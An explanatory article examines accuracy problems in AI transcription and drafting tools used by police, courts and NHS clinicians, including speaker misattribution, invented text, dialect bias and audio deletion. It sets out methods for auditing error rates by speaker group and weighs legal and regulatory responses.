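Axon also says it turned "creativity" off to prevent speculation. This probably refers to a setting that makes a language model choose the most likely next word more often. It may well reduce embellishment, but it can't correct errors in the transcript.

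When people at the scene speak both Spanish and English, Draft One writes the whole report in English without a human translator. A sentence that the report attributes to a Spanish speaker is therefore a machine translation of a machine transcript. A prosecutor who reads only the report doesn't see the Spanish words or any sign that they may have been transcribed wrongly.

The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer should add details, though EFF points out that officers can delete them. After editing, the officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that the text matches the officer's recollection. The officer can then paste the report into the department's records system.

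### What remains after the officer signs

EFF's 2025 investigation found that nobody could reliably tell which parts of a report the officer wrote and which the software wrote, because every draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

The software's log records that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. A supervisor could therefore confirm that every officer had signed without knowing whether any of them had corrected anything. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had on at least three occasions let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

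Some departments can't list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure at the end of each one, so its staff could search for the product's name. They found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025, or about 25 a day. Axon had its own list of Draft One reports and exported the data for the Frederick police when a journalist asked for it.

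Axon does not appear to have answered EFF's findings point by point, but it has defended the design. Axon says on its product page that the log supports transparency "without storing the draft itself", but also that it securely stores body camera transcripts and report drafts. The two statements may be compatible if "drafts" means text that officers have submitted to Axon's own records system, which an Axon manager said was the only place the company kept that text. A department that needs to recover the original draft should get a clearer answer before it buys the product.

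Axon also cites a study in which 24 experts, including district attorneys, compared police reports written with and without Draft One. The experts found the two kinds equally comprehensive, neutral and objective, and preferred the Draft One reports for terminology and coherence. Axon does not list accuracy among the qualities they compared. The experts would have needed the footage to judge it, since a report can be coherent without being accurate.

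### Laws on AI-written police reports

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires police to disclose when they used AI to write any part of an official report. The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report. Most importantly for later checks, the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. While the bill was still before the legislature, EFF pointed out that Axon's Draft One could not comply because it discarded its drafts. A California department can therefore use Draft One lawfully only if Axon has changed it or the department saves the first draft some other way.

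Utah passed a weaker law the same year. It requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-written text and requires the officer to certify that the report is accurate, but it does not require anyone to keep the draft. A defence lawyer in Utah can learn that software helped write a report but may not be able to find out which sentences it wrote.

Suppose a witness says "He don't be in that neighborhood", and the final report says that she and her friends were going there. A saved first draft can show whether the software or the officer put that sentence in the report, but a lawyer needs the footage to find out what the witness said. The transcript would help to establish whether the recogniser or the language model made the mistake.

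An investigator with the footage could also run Draft One again. But a later version of the software might produce a different draft, so the result would be weak evidence of the draft the officer originally saw.

Axon's worry about having to disclose drafts has some basis. A defence lawyer could use a mistake the officer had properly corrected to suggest that the officer had changed the story. A legislature could reduce this risk by specifying that the draft is the software's text and not a statement by the officer. Privacy is a weaker reason for deleting drafts, because a department that keeps the footage still has everything people said at the scene.

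### Who said what

A draft transcript can have every word right and still be badly wrong about who spoke. In *AI vs. human transcription*, Piza and Reid (2026) compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body camera videos from a large American police department. The videos covered 73 incidents and ran for about 23 hours. The AI transcripts contained much the same words as the human-edited ones but were noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially when several people were talking.

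Suppose an officer asks a suspect, "Did you hit him?" A bystander talking to someone else says "yeah", and the software attributes the word to the suspect. The transcript now contains a confession the suspect didn't make. Its word error rate (WER) is still zero because every word is correct, so a department that chose its software by WER could buy a system that often makes this mistake.

The human-edited transcripts may also have made the AI's choice of words look better than it was. If the editors started from the AI's text, they may have left in some of its mistakes, which a comparison of the two versions would miss. Piza and Reid compared AI with human editing, not one dialect with another, so their result doesn't show whether software confuses speakers of some dialects more often than others.

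They conclude that AI transcripts are suitable for searching large amounts of footage but should not replace human transcription where it matters who said something. The distinction is sensible because an investigator who searches hundreds of hours for the word "knife" can watch each result before relying on it, while a prosecutor who quotes a suspect from a report may never open the video.

Software can also transcribe a television as if it were a person at the scene. In January 2026, an AI-drafted police report from Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* was playing at the scene, and the software treated the film's dialogue as part of the encounter, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). That error was obvious, but dialogue from a crime drama could have added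 a believable threat to the report, and an officer who had ignored the programme might not have known where the line came from.

### Why appeals depend on the transcript

Appeal judges decide whether the trial court made a mistake serious enough to change the result, rather than holding the trial again. Both sides have to argue from the same account of what happened. In US federal courts, Rule 10 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure defines that account as the papers and exhibits filed in the trial court, the list of docket entries and the transcript, if there is one. Federal law presumes that the certified transcript is correct unless someone shows otherwise.

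Under the same rule, the trial court settles any dispute between the parties about whether the record shows what really happened, and changes the record to match its decision. When an important passage is missing or wrong by accident, the parties can agree on a correction, or either the trial court or the appeal court can order one.

This works well if the trial judge remembers the testimony or can listen to it. Otherwise, the judge may have only the court reporter's shorthand notes. Federal courts must keep these notes for at least ten years, which helps if the reporter wrote the right word in shorthand but mistyped it later. But a reporter who heard "he" as "we" will have written "we" in the notes too, so the notes can't be used to find errors like those Philadelphia's reporters made with African American English (AAE).

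Somebody also has to notice the error in time. The lawyer on an appeal may not have been at the trial, and a witness who goes home after testifying has little reason to read the transcript. Witnesses have a better chance of catching errors in a deposition, because the federal rules give them a right to review the transcript that trial witnesses don't have. If the witness or a party asks for a review before the deposition ends, the witness gets 30 days to read the transcript and list changes, with reasons.

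### Courts that keep the sound

The Ohio court where the reporter corrects an AI draft digitally records every proceeding, according to Court News Ohio. The transcript is made from that recording, so if a party later disputes a line, the judge can listen to the original speech.

According to CalMatters' *No court reporter?* (2026), California law forbade electronic recording in most cases until the state supreme court's August ruling. Now a litigant without a reporter may get a sound recording, while a litigant with a reporter may get a transcript and no recording to check it against. If the microphones work, a witness might be better off with no reporter than with one who doesn't know the witness's dialect.

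Court recordings don't always preserve what was said. A 2024 article in ABA Journal says that appeal courts have reversed or vacated convictions because of faulty digital recording and transcription equipment. It also describes the 2023 murder trial of Alex Murdaugh, a South Carolina lawyer, whose defence team ordered a rough transcript made from a digital recording of the previous day's proceedings. The draft was so poor that the court discussed it the next day. A recording is therefore useful for checking a court reporter's work, but using one instead of a reporter is risky unless someone checks during the hearing that the equipment is picking up every speaker.

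The Texas ruling of December 2026 on AI transcription will probably make recordings more important. The case began as an employment dispute between Patrick Hughey and Reddico Construction, according to ABA Journal. The trial court had struck a deposition transcript that Hughey's side prepared with a service called Skribe.ai. The ruling forbids only blanket bans, so judges can presumably still reject an inaccurate transcript. If a certified reporter prepared the transcript, a judge can at least question the person who heard the testimony. With an AI transcript, the judge may have only the recording and the memories of the people who were there.

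American courts do not yet have one agreed approach to AI transcription tools. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) reported in October that the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises state courts, had identified risks as well as benefits, including easier access to transcripts in states short of court reporters. The center also works on AI policy with the Thomson Reuters Institute, a legal publisher's research arm, whose *How to navigate ethics for common AI use cases in courts* urges courts to evaluate transcription and translation tools carefully before using them. Such advice doesn't oblige any court to keep a recording or to test a tool on local dialects.

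### Notes from the consulting room

AI scribes, also known as ambient voice technology, draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, written for hospital executives, describes how the software records the patient and clinician in the background, transcribes their conversation, and turns the transcript into a summary or letter. The clinician reviews the draft after the visit. Doctors no longer have to type while a patient is talking, and in a large London pilot more of them reported being able to give patients their full attention.

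NHS England's overview does not say how long to keep the audio, and some suppliers delete it. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, which built its medical scribe on Whisper, erased the original recordings for "data safety reasons". A doctor who reviews a Nabla draft must rely on memory. If a patient complains about the note a month later, neither the patient nor the doctor can replay the conversation.

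Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began looking into AI scribes after patients complained of errors in their medical records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes several cases from the watchdog's August warning. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning there was none, but the scribe had dropped "null". Another scribe replaced a drug with one with a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned it.

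The invented Prozac instruction is the most troubling error for a reviewer because the finished note would look the same whether the software misheard another word, invented text during a silence, or added a plausible detail to the summary. Someone with the audio and the intermediate transcript could find the cause, and the supplier could then fix the right part of the system.

These cases don't show how often AI scribes make mistakes. Healthwatch England collected the 44 stories in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) from people who chose to take part, and people who have had a bad experience are more likely to write in. Healthwatch also says it doesn't know whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians who write their own notes. One patient said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

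Still, several patients had found errors that their clinicians missed. One, a health professional, recognised a wrong diagnosis in the summary and got it corrected. Many other patients wouldn't know enough medicine to do the same, and some wouldn't know that software had written the note. Nearly 90 per cent of people with a recent appointment said they weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one.

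An audit in Ontario avoided the missing-audio problem by using staged consultations, so the auditors could know exactly what had been said. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the province's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. Scribes that the provincial government had recommended regularly produced wrong, incomplete or invented information. But two conversations can cover very few accents, and actors may speak more clearly than patients in pain.

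### Why most basic scribes are not medical devices

The MHRA, the British regulator for medicines and medical devices, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on 29 July 2026. The guidance treats some scribes as medical devices and others as ordinary software. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) explains that a product falls outside the device rules if its only purpose is to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Stanciuc points out that tools outside the rules don't face the tests of safety and effectiveness that a device must pass before doctors use it.

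It is reasonable to distinguish a program that types what people say from one that recommends a treatment, because the first does less and a clinician should catch its mistakes. But this distinction depends heavily on clinicians' review, and doctors who checked dictated notes left many errors in them. A dropped "no" can also affect a patient's treatment as much as a bad recommendation can.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that the rules give too much weight to what the manufacturer says the product is for. Two companies could sell nearly identical software and face different rules because they described it differently. The college also worries that individual clinicians and hospital trusts will have to take full responsibility for errors, which a device manufacturer would otherwise share. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that the decision relies on doctors to judge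 the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

English hospitals have some other protection, but it is limited. In January 2026 NHS England published a registry of the first 19 suppliers of AI scribes that met its core requirements. According to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), the suppliers had certified themselves. By the end of August, the health service was using 27 scribes.

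Regulating every AI scribe as a medical device wouldn't necessarily fix unequal error. A manufacturer could show that its product was safe on average even if it made many more mistakes for some patients. People told Healthwatch England they feared that scribes would make more mistakes for patients with regional accents, speech difficulties or English as a second language. One patient with a communication disability found that the AI-generated notes didn't match what the patient had meant to say.

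The best evidence for the fear is the small study of home-care patients in New York, in which recognisers were less accurate for Black patients. The researchers could measure this gap only because they had recordings. A home-care agency that deletes its audio once the software has written a note can't find out whether its own patients face the same gap. Comparing the length of notes or the number of complaints would give only weak evidence, because Black patients' notes might be shorter for other reasons, and patients who never read their notes won't complain about them.

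### Privacy and the means of checking

Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings of medical consultations. A recording contains the patient's voice, which identifies them, and remarks that no doctor would put in a note. Hackers could steal it, a court might order the clinic to hand it over, and a supplier might want to use it to train software. In Healthwatch England's poll of 4,039 adults, 48 per cent were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23 per cent were comfortable with one when discussing domestic abuse. A patient who fears that the wrong person will hear the recording may not tell the doctor something important, and even an accurate transcript would then leave it out.

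The note stays in the patient's record after the audio is deleted, often for decades, and other doctors act on it. Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' advice, carries a warning to businesses that an AI-generated record may become the only record of a meeting, and that people may find it hard to disprove months or years later. A patient who discovers a false diagnosis when applying for insurance faces the same problem. Deleting the audio prevents others from hearing it, but also makes it harder for the patient to correct the note.

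When transcription errors are more common for one group of patients, deleting the audio harms that group more. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 in 100 notes contain a serious uncorrected error for one group and 4 in 100 for another, and that patients in both groups could use the audio to get half of these errors corrected. If the clinic deletes the audio, the first group loses four corrections per 100 notes and the second loses two. But some people in the first group, such as immigrants who worry about who might obtain the recording, may also have the most to fear from the clinic keeping it.

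A clinic could keep each recording only until the patient has had time to read the note and challenge it, and allow access only when someone disputes the text. The retention period would need to start when the patient receives the note. If a clinic deletes recordings after seven days and sends notes after ten, patients can't use the audio to correct them.

A clinic could also offer patients a copy of the recording before deleting its own, or offer to turn the scribe off for a sensitive part of the appointment, as Healthwatch England recommends. It also wants services to tell people how long they keep data and whom to contact about errors. Four in five people in its poll wanted clinicians to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent. Clinicians in England do not currently need opt-in consent to use a scribe for direct care, though NHS guidance says they should tell patients at the start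 of the session.

Courts and police departments need to keep recordings longer, because a prisoner may appeal or reopen a case years after an interview. They also have less reason to delete recordings for the sake of the speaker, who is often the person who needs them most. A court can seal the recording of a closed hearing and still let the parties' lawyers listen to a disputed passage.

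## How an audit can find where the error enters

Recordings that let one litigant dispute one line can also show an agency whether its records are worse for some groups of speakers. If they are, the agency needs to know why. The cause could be the microphones, the recogniser, the software that scores the text, or reviewers who miss more of one group's errors, and each of these needs a different remedy. Auditors can separate the causes by comparing the text at every step with what people said. They would:

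1. Keep the audio and every version of the text, from the recogniser's first draft to the signed record.
2. Draw a sample of speakers from each group.
3. Have people who know the dialect transcribe the sample from the audio.
4. Count errors by group, comparing recordings of similar quality.
5. Count consequential errors separately.
6. Run the later step on both the careful transcript and the working one, and compare the results.
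7. Measure how many errors reviewers correct for each group.

No published study appears to have done all seven.

### Which speakers, and how many

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends that auditors write down the setting, the dialects, the expected users and the level of risk before they choose any test material. Auditors are then less likely to settle for whatever recordings are available. The best material is usually the agency's own interviews, because people may speak differently in a test. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. Respondents described switching out of their dialect and over-pronouncing words so that voice software would understand them. Volunteers who know they are testing a recogniser may do the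 same, so the test would understate the errors in real interviews.

The auditors also need enough people. Suppose that 5 per cent of one group's utterances contain a consequential error and 10 per cent of another's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of utterances needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

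where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This comes to about 430.

The formula assumes that the utterances are independent, which is reasonable only if each comes from a different person. Ten utterances from one person share a voice, an accent and probably a microphone, so they contain less information than ten from different people. To correct for this, auditors multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of utterances per speaker and ρ is the correlation between utterances from the same speaker. If ρ is 0.2, the audit needs:

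| Utterances per speaker | Utterances per group | Speakers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 430 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 50 | 4,600 | 93 |
| 100 | 8,900 | 89 |

Longer recordings soon stop helping. Even with unlimited speech from each person, this audit would need at least 86 people per group. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, so auditors should estimate it from a small pilot before they fix the sample size.

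A large agency can afford this. If each utterance lasts ten seconds, 1,200 from each of two groups add up to less than seven hours of audio. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that transcription takes four to ten times as long as the recording, which would mean roughly 27 to 67 hours of work, or twice that if two people transcribe everything. A small court might not record 120 speakers of a dialect in a year, and would then have to pool its recordings with other courts.

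An audit needs fewer speakers to detect a large gap in word error rate (WER) than a small one. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) calculate that detecting a gap of 10 percentage points requires about 35 speakers per group, if individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a 5-point gap would require about 140 speakers per group.

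Auditors who ignore which utterances come from the same speaker may report a gap in error rates between groups that doesn't exist. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) shows this with simulated data. Both groups had the same underlying error rate and 5,000 utterances each, but a conventional test that ignored who was speaking often found a significant difference. False alarms were more common when there were fewer speakers or when speakers differed more from one another.

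One remedy is to resample whole speakers, as *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) recommends. A computer draws speakers at random from each group, allowing repeats, keeps all of each chosen speaker's utterances and recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results give a margin of error that reflects the number of speakers, not the number of utterances.

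### Making the reference transcripts

Every later figure depends on the reference transcripts. An agency could buy them from a transcription service, but *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* found that such services make more mistakes with Black English. If the service and the recogniser make the same mistake, the audit will count the recogniser's error as correct.

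Even competent transcribers differ. Heuser and colleagues (2024) compared four human transcripts of African American English (AAE): one from the linguists who built the collection, two from the company Rev and one from its competitor Amberscript. When they scored one human transcript against another, as if it were a machine's output, the word error rate (WER) was roughly 10 to 20 per cent. A speech recogniser's WER could change by 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript they used as the reference.

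The largest share of the differences came from how literally the transcribers recorded fillers, repetitions and false starts, and the next largest came from AAE grammar. In its style guide, Rev told transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". For a sentence like "He don't be in that neighborhood", a transcriber may be unable to do both. Heuser and colleagues had labeled the speakers as African American when ordering one of the Rev transcripts, hoping to get transcribers who knew the dialect. The two Rev versions were still more alike than any other pair, so the label made less difference than changing companies.

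Five points is a large share of many reported gaps. If transcribers tidy AAE but leave mainstream English alone, the choice of reference could create or hide a gap of that size. Auditors should therefore write their own transcription rules before anyone starts, such as keeping "done" and habitual "be" and never adding a missing "is". They should choose transcribers by testing their comprehension of the dialect. Two people should transcribe each recording separately, and the audit should report how much they differed, since a gap smaller than their disagreement is hard to interpret.

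The transcribers should also start from the audio, not from the machine's draft. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting the recogniser's output, one linguist after another. They missed several errors in the early rounds and caught them only because they went through several more rounds. They concluded that their phonetic training had not necessarily protected them from the draft's influence.

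### Averaging and recording quality

Pooling all of a group's words gives talkative people more weight. If one person supplies 90 utterances with a WER of 10 per cent and another supplies ten equally long ones with a WER of 40 per cent, the pooled rate is 13 per cent, while the average of the two speakers' rates is 25 per cent. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first, which makes sense when the aim is to measure how the system treats people.

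They also suggest removing speakers with extreme error rates, because a few unusual voices can distort the average of a small group. That is reasonable for a study of a typical speaker but risky for an audit, because the person whose interview came out as gibberish may be the one the system harms most. Auditors could publish the results with and without these speakers.

An audit needs to compare recordings of similar quality because errors caused by a poor microphone can be mistaken for errors caused by dialect. Ezema and colleagues compared the same phrases spoken by Black and white tutors only when their signal-to-noise ratios were within 6 decibels, twice the smallest difference a listener can notice. But matching can hide a real disadvantage. If police record one group mostly in the street and another mostly in a quiet office, the first group gets worse transcripts, whatever the cause.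 An audit should therefore report both the gap that occurs in practice and the gap between matched recordings. The agency can reduce the difference between these two figures with better microphones, but it needs a better recogniser to reduce the gap between matched recordings.

### Three common faults in scoring

Mei and colleagues identified three faults in the usual way of auditing recognisers. They ran 4,342 speech segments from people with aphasia, a language disorder, and 1,843 from a comparison group through services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. All six were less accurate for people with aphasia. Rev AI had the lowest WER, at 12 per cent for people with aphasia and 6 per cent for the comparison group, and Microsoft had the highest, at 17 and 9 per cent. The transcripts date from October 2023, but their age doesn't affect the faults in method.

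Many auditors clean the text in only one way before they score it. They might delete only "um", or unfinished words and repetitions as well. Mei and colleagues tried five levels of cleaning. On aphasic speech, OpenAI's Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's service with little cleaning, but significantly less accurate with extensive cleaning. A company could therefore pick the cleaning method that favours its product.

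The researchers asked six people with aphasia which version of a sentence they preferred. All six chose the cleanest, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", which they thought best reflected what they had meant. Some of them recognised that a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery would want the stumbles left in.

In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring against a clean reference is unjust to people with aphasia. They had trained transcribers make three references for the same nine hours of speech. One was verbatim, one was clean, and one followed a legal style that keeps hedges such as "I think" but drops minor stumbles. They then scored a recogniser that was designed to write down every stumble:

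| Reference | Comparison group | Non-fluent aphasia | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 4.0% | 17.5% | 13.5 |
| Legal | 5.7% | 19.6% | 13.9 |
| Clean | 8.8% | 30.4% | 21.7 |

The recogniser's output was the same in every row. Against the clean reference, each "um" that it correctly wrote down counted as an error, and people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words, hesitate more. A newer recogniser from the same company produced clean text, and its gap against the clean reference was 13.8 points. So most of the extra eight points probably came from comparing transcripts in two different styles, rather than from any unfairness in the clean reference itself. Only 12 of the speakers had non-fluent aphasia, so all of these gaps are imprecise.

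Choi and colleagues want auditors to report the range of WERs across all legitimate transcription styles. Reporting a range is more honest than picking one convenient number, but a court still has to know which end of the range applies to its records. Auditors could choose the style that suits the record's purpose before they see any results, clean the reference and the machine transcript in the same way, and report the scores for the other styles as a check.

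Automatic cleaning can also erase real errors. *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of transcription services, used a language model to remove harmless differences between the machine's text and the reference, such as "52" and "fifty-two". Of the 263 errors that human raters had marked as significant, the model rewrote 12 to match the reference. An audit of the cleaned text would therefore have missed nearly 5% of the significant errors, even though using the raw text instead changed no service's overall score by more than 0.6 points.

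Another fault is comparing groups that are too broad. In the aphasia study, the average WER was 7 per cent for the comparison group, 13 per cent for fluent aphasia and 21 per cent for non-fluent aphasia, so a single figure for aphasia describes neither kind well. The best product also depends on the subgroup. Whisper ranked third of the six services for people with the mildest type and last for those with the most severe, although only 12 people had the most severe type.

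A difference between broad groups can also have a cause other than the trait that defines them. Herron and colleagues ran three recognisers on Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 people. Men appeared to have about twice the error rate of women, and several groups of non-native speakers seemed to do better than native speakers. But the men in the collection were far more likely than the women to be African American. When the researchers compared only people who were alike in every other recorded respect, the difference between men and women largely disappeared. Black speakers still had higher error rates than average. Their errors had also raised the average for native speakers, which explains much of why non-native speakers seemed to do better.

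Each finer subgroup needs its own 35 or 120 speakers, so auditors can't examine every combination. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) used software to group users by how similar their voices sounded. The WER of the worst-served group was about 65 per cent higher than the best-served group's, a wider gap than the researchers found between groups defined by location and demographics. The worst-served group contained 10 per cent of users, compared with 0.8 per cent under the demographic method, but the researchers had not worked out who those users were. An agency could use this method to look for people it had overlooked, but it would still have to identify them before it could report who was at risk.

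The remaining fault is to report only WER. Mei and colleagues confirmed invented passages in 56 of Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them of people with aphasia. So few passages would hardly change an average over more than six thousand segments. The researchers recommend also reporting a separate rate for invented text and measures of meaning.

### Coding consequential errors

Someone has to read the errors to count the ones that matter. Harrington and colleagues sorted substitutions by meaning, sense and sound, and an audit could start from that method. The meaning changed in 88.5 per cent of cases, but many of those changes would be harmless. For example, "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that", which might be crucial in a fraud interview and irrelevant in a chat about football.

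The coders therefore need to know what the record is for. In an audit of police interviews, a detective and a defence lawyer could each mark the consequential errors. They should work separately and report how often they agreed. Ideally they wouldn't know which group a speaker belongs to, although dialect grammar will sometimes reveal it. The audit should also compare utterances of similar length across groups, because longer utterances can contain more errors.

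The coding has to cover missing and added words too, which Harrington and colleagues did not assess systematically. In one of their recordings, the software left out eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words. In another place it turned "York" into "New York".

Auditors who want to know why errors happen should listen to the recordings of some of them. Scott and colleagues checked 200 errors against the audio and found evidence of the suspected pronunciation in about 85 per cent of those they had blamed on pronunciation. Auditors who infer causes from text alone may be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time.

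### Swapping the transcript

A transcript substitution test measures what transcription errors do to a later score or decision. Auditors run the later step twice, once on the reference transcript and once on the working transcript of the same speech. Only the text differs, so a consistent difference in the results must come from transcription. If the software gives slightly different answers each time, the auditors should run it several times on each text. If the later step is a human decision, different people should read the two versions, because someone who read both would remember the first.

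Some products accept only audio, so the customer cannot run the test. Before it signs the contract, an agency can ask for a way to submit its own transcripts.

Ezema and colleagues' study of maths tutors includes the figures for such a test. Experts and a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) looked for "talk moves" in what the tutors said. The table shows the percentage of utterances in which they found one:

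| | Black tutors | White tutors | Black tutors' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, human transcripts | 27.1 | 23.3 | 3.8 |
| Classifier, human transcripts | 25.5 | 22.2 | 3.3 |
| Classifier, machine transcripts | 20.2 | 19.8 | 0.4 |

When the classifier replaced the experts, Black tutors lost 1.6 points and white tutors lost 1.1, a difference of 0.5. When machine transcripts replaced human ones, Black tutors lost another 5.3 points and white tutors another 2.4, a difference of 2.9. In total, Black tutors lost 3.4 points more than white tutors, and about 85 per cent of that extra loss arose in transcription. The nonprofit would gain more from improving the speech recogniser than from improving the classifier.

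An audit of the final scores alone would have reported near-equality, and nobody would have had a reason to look at the recogniser.

These are point estimates from 13 tutors in each group, and the study gives no margin of error for the 2.9 or the 0.5. The classifier's share is so small that it could easily be zero. Resampling whole tutors would show how much the split depends on a few individuals.

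Percentages like these can also hide mistakes that cancel out. If the classifier misses one talk move and wrongly reports another, the total stays the same. On human transcripts its totals were within two points of the experts', yet its F1 score was only about 0.65. So auditors should also compare the results utterance by utterance, and count missed moves and false ones separately.

A deeper problem is that errors at different stages can interact. The split above changes the judge first and the transcript second. Auditors could also change the transcript first, by asking experts to label the machine transcripts. Ezema and colleagues did not do this, but if the experts had found talk moves in 24.1 per cent of the Black tutors' utterances and 21.5 per cent of the white tutors', transcription would account for only 1.2 points of the extra loss and the classifier for 2.2, with the total still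 3.4. This could happen if experts can guess a missing "why" from the rest of a question and the classifier can't. The loss would then depend on both the missing word and the classifier's inability to cope without it, and no calculation could attribute the loss wholly to one of them.

The tutoring study shows some sign of such interaction. Retraining the recogniser reduced transcription errors for white tutors but did not make their scores more accurate. Training the classifier on both human and machine transcripts lowered its F1 score for white tutors from 0.64 to 0.60, even on human transcripts. An agency that changes one part of the system should therefore repeat the whole test.

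An audit should also test the version of the classifier that is in use. Ezema and colleagues deliberately chose one that judged each utterance alone, although more accurate versions also use the surrounding utterances. Those versions might recover some of the information lost in transcription.

### What reviewers correct

To audit the review stage, auditors compare the reference transcript with both the draft and the signed version. They can then see which errors the reviewer corrected, left in or introduced. For example, if drafts of AAE interviews contain 60 consequential errors and reviewers correct 30 but add six, 36 remain. Review has then reduced the total by only 40 per cent, although reviewers corrected half of the original errors.

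The auditors should do this count separately for each group and each kind of error. Harrington and colleagues mention a pilot study in which fewer than half the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good. An agency that found the same could tell its reviewers to replay the audio for every name and every "he" or "we".

The agency can also run the signed transcripts through the later step, adding another row to the stage-by-stage comparison. If their scores are close to those from the reference transcripts for both groups, review is working. If they are close for only one group, the agency should check whether the reviewers know the other group's dialect.

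Counting edits is a poor substitute for this. A draft may have few edits because it was accurate, or because the reviewer signed it without reading it.

### Error thresholds for use

An agency that has measured its errors must decide how many it will accept. *A Validation Framework for Automated Transcription in Social Science* proposes limits for each segment of a transcript:

| Segment | Proposed treatment |
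|---|---|
| WER below 10% | Reliable for most purposes |
| WER of 10–25% | Review selectively |
| WER above 25% | Transcribe again in full |
| Contains invented text | Exclude |

The researchers tried these limits on a Connecticut pardon hearing. Of its 87 segments, 30 had a WER above 25 per cent, so a person would have had to transcribe over a third of the segments again. The median WER was 18.9 per cent and the mean was 40.4 per cent, probably because a few segments with text repeated many times raised the mean.

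Limits like these help sociologists decide whether they can analyse a large set of transcripts, but they suit decisions about individuals less well. A transcript that drops one "not" in twenty words has a WER of 5 per cent and would count as reliable. A three-word answer with one harmless slip has a WER of 33 per cent and would be sent back. The classification also depends on the style of the reference. Choi and colleagues' recogniser, which preserves stumbles, had an overall WER of 9.8 per cent against the verbatim reference and 17.4 per cent against the clean one, so the same output would fall into two different classes.

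Also, only researchers can choose to exclude segments. A sociologist can leave the Spanish-speaking applicant's segment out of a dataset, though excluding such segments may remove mostly the people whom the software serves worst. A pardon board has to consider what the applicant said, so it must get the segment transcribed properly.

The limits are also hard to apply in practice, because calculating a segment's WER requires a reference transcript, and anyone who has one doesn't need the machine's version. In daily use, an agency can apply the limits only to a sample and assume that similar recordings have similar error rates.

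An agency should at least apply any limit to each group separately. If four in five speakers have a WER of 6 per cent and the rest have 21 per cent, the average is 9 per cent, so the system can meet an overall limit that it exceeds for the second group. A limit on consequential errors would be better still, and the agency should set it before seeing the results. The limit could be much higher for searching old footage than for quoting a confession.

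### When the audio is gone

Without the recording, auditors can still look for text that is visibly wrong, such as nonsense, repeated sentences or statements that contradict each other, but they would miss most errors. In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, 59 per cent of errors were substitutions, and about half of those made no sense in context, so visible nonsense accounted for only about 29 per cent of errors. Another 37 per cent were deletions, which a reader can notice only if they leave a broken sentence.

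Comparing groups by the text alone could rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the software makes 10 errors per hundred words for one group, 6 of them nonsense, and 14 for another, 5 of them nonsense. Without the audio, auditors would notice only the nonsense and conclude that the second group had the better transcripts.

If the agency kept the drafts, the auditors can compare them with the signed versions. This shows what reviewers changed for each group, but not whether the changes were right. The auditors can also ask speakers to check their own records, as some patients have done with clinical notes. People remember what they meant better than the words they used, so this works best for facts such as a diagnosis or a date. Speakers who agree may also differ from those who decline.

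An agency with no recordings can test its software on new speech. It could ask speakers from each group for permission to keep their recordings for a few months. A clinic could instead stage consultations, as the auditors in Ontario did, but include enough speakers of each dialect and give everyone the same facts. Speakers should put those facts in their own words, because a script in standard English would remove the dialect's grammar. The audio would show what each speaker said, and the auditors could take it through all the remaining steps.

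Such a test measures the current software, which the supplier may have updated since the software wrote the older notes. The staged speakers may also speak more clearly than patients who were ill or upset. If the test finds a large gap, the agency has good reason to distrust its older notes about the worse-served group, but it can't tell which of those notes are wrong.
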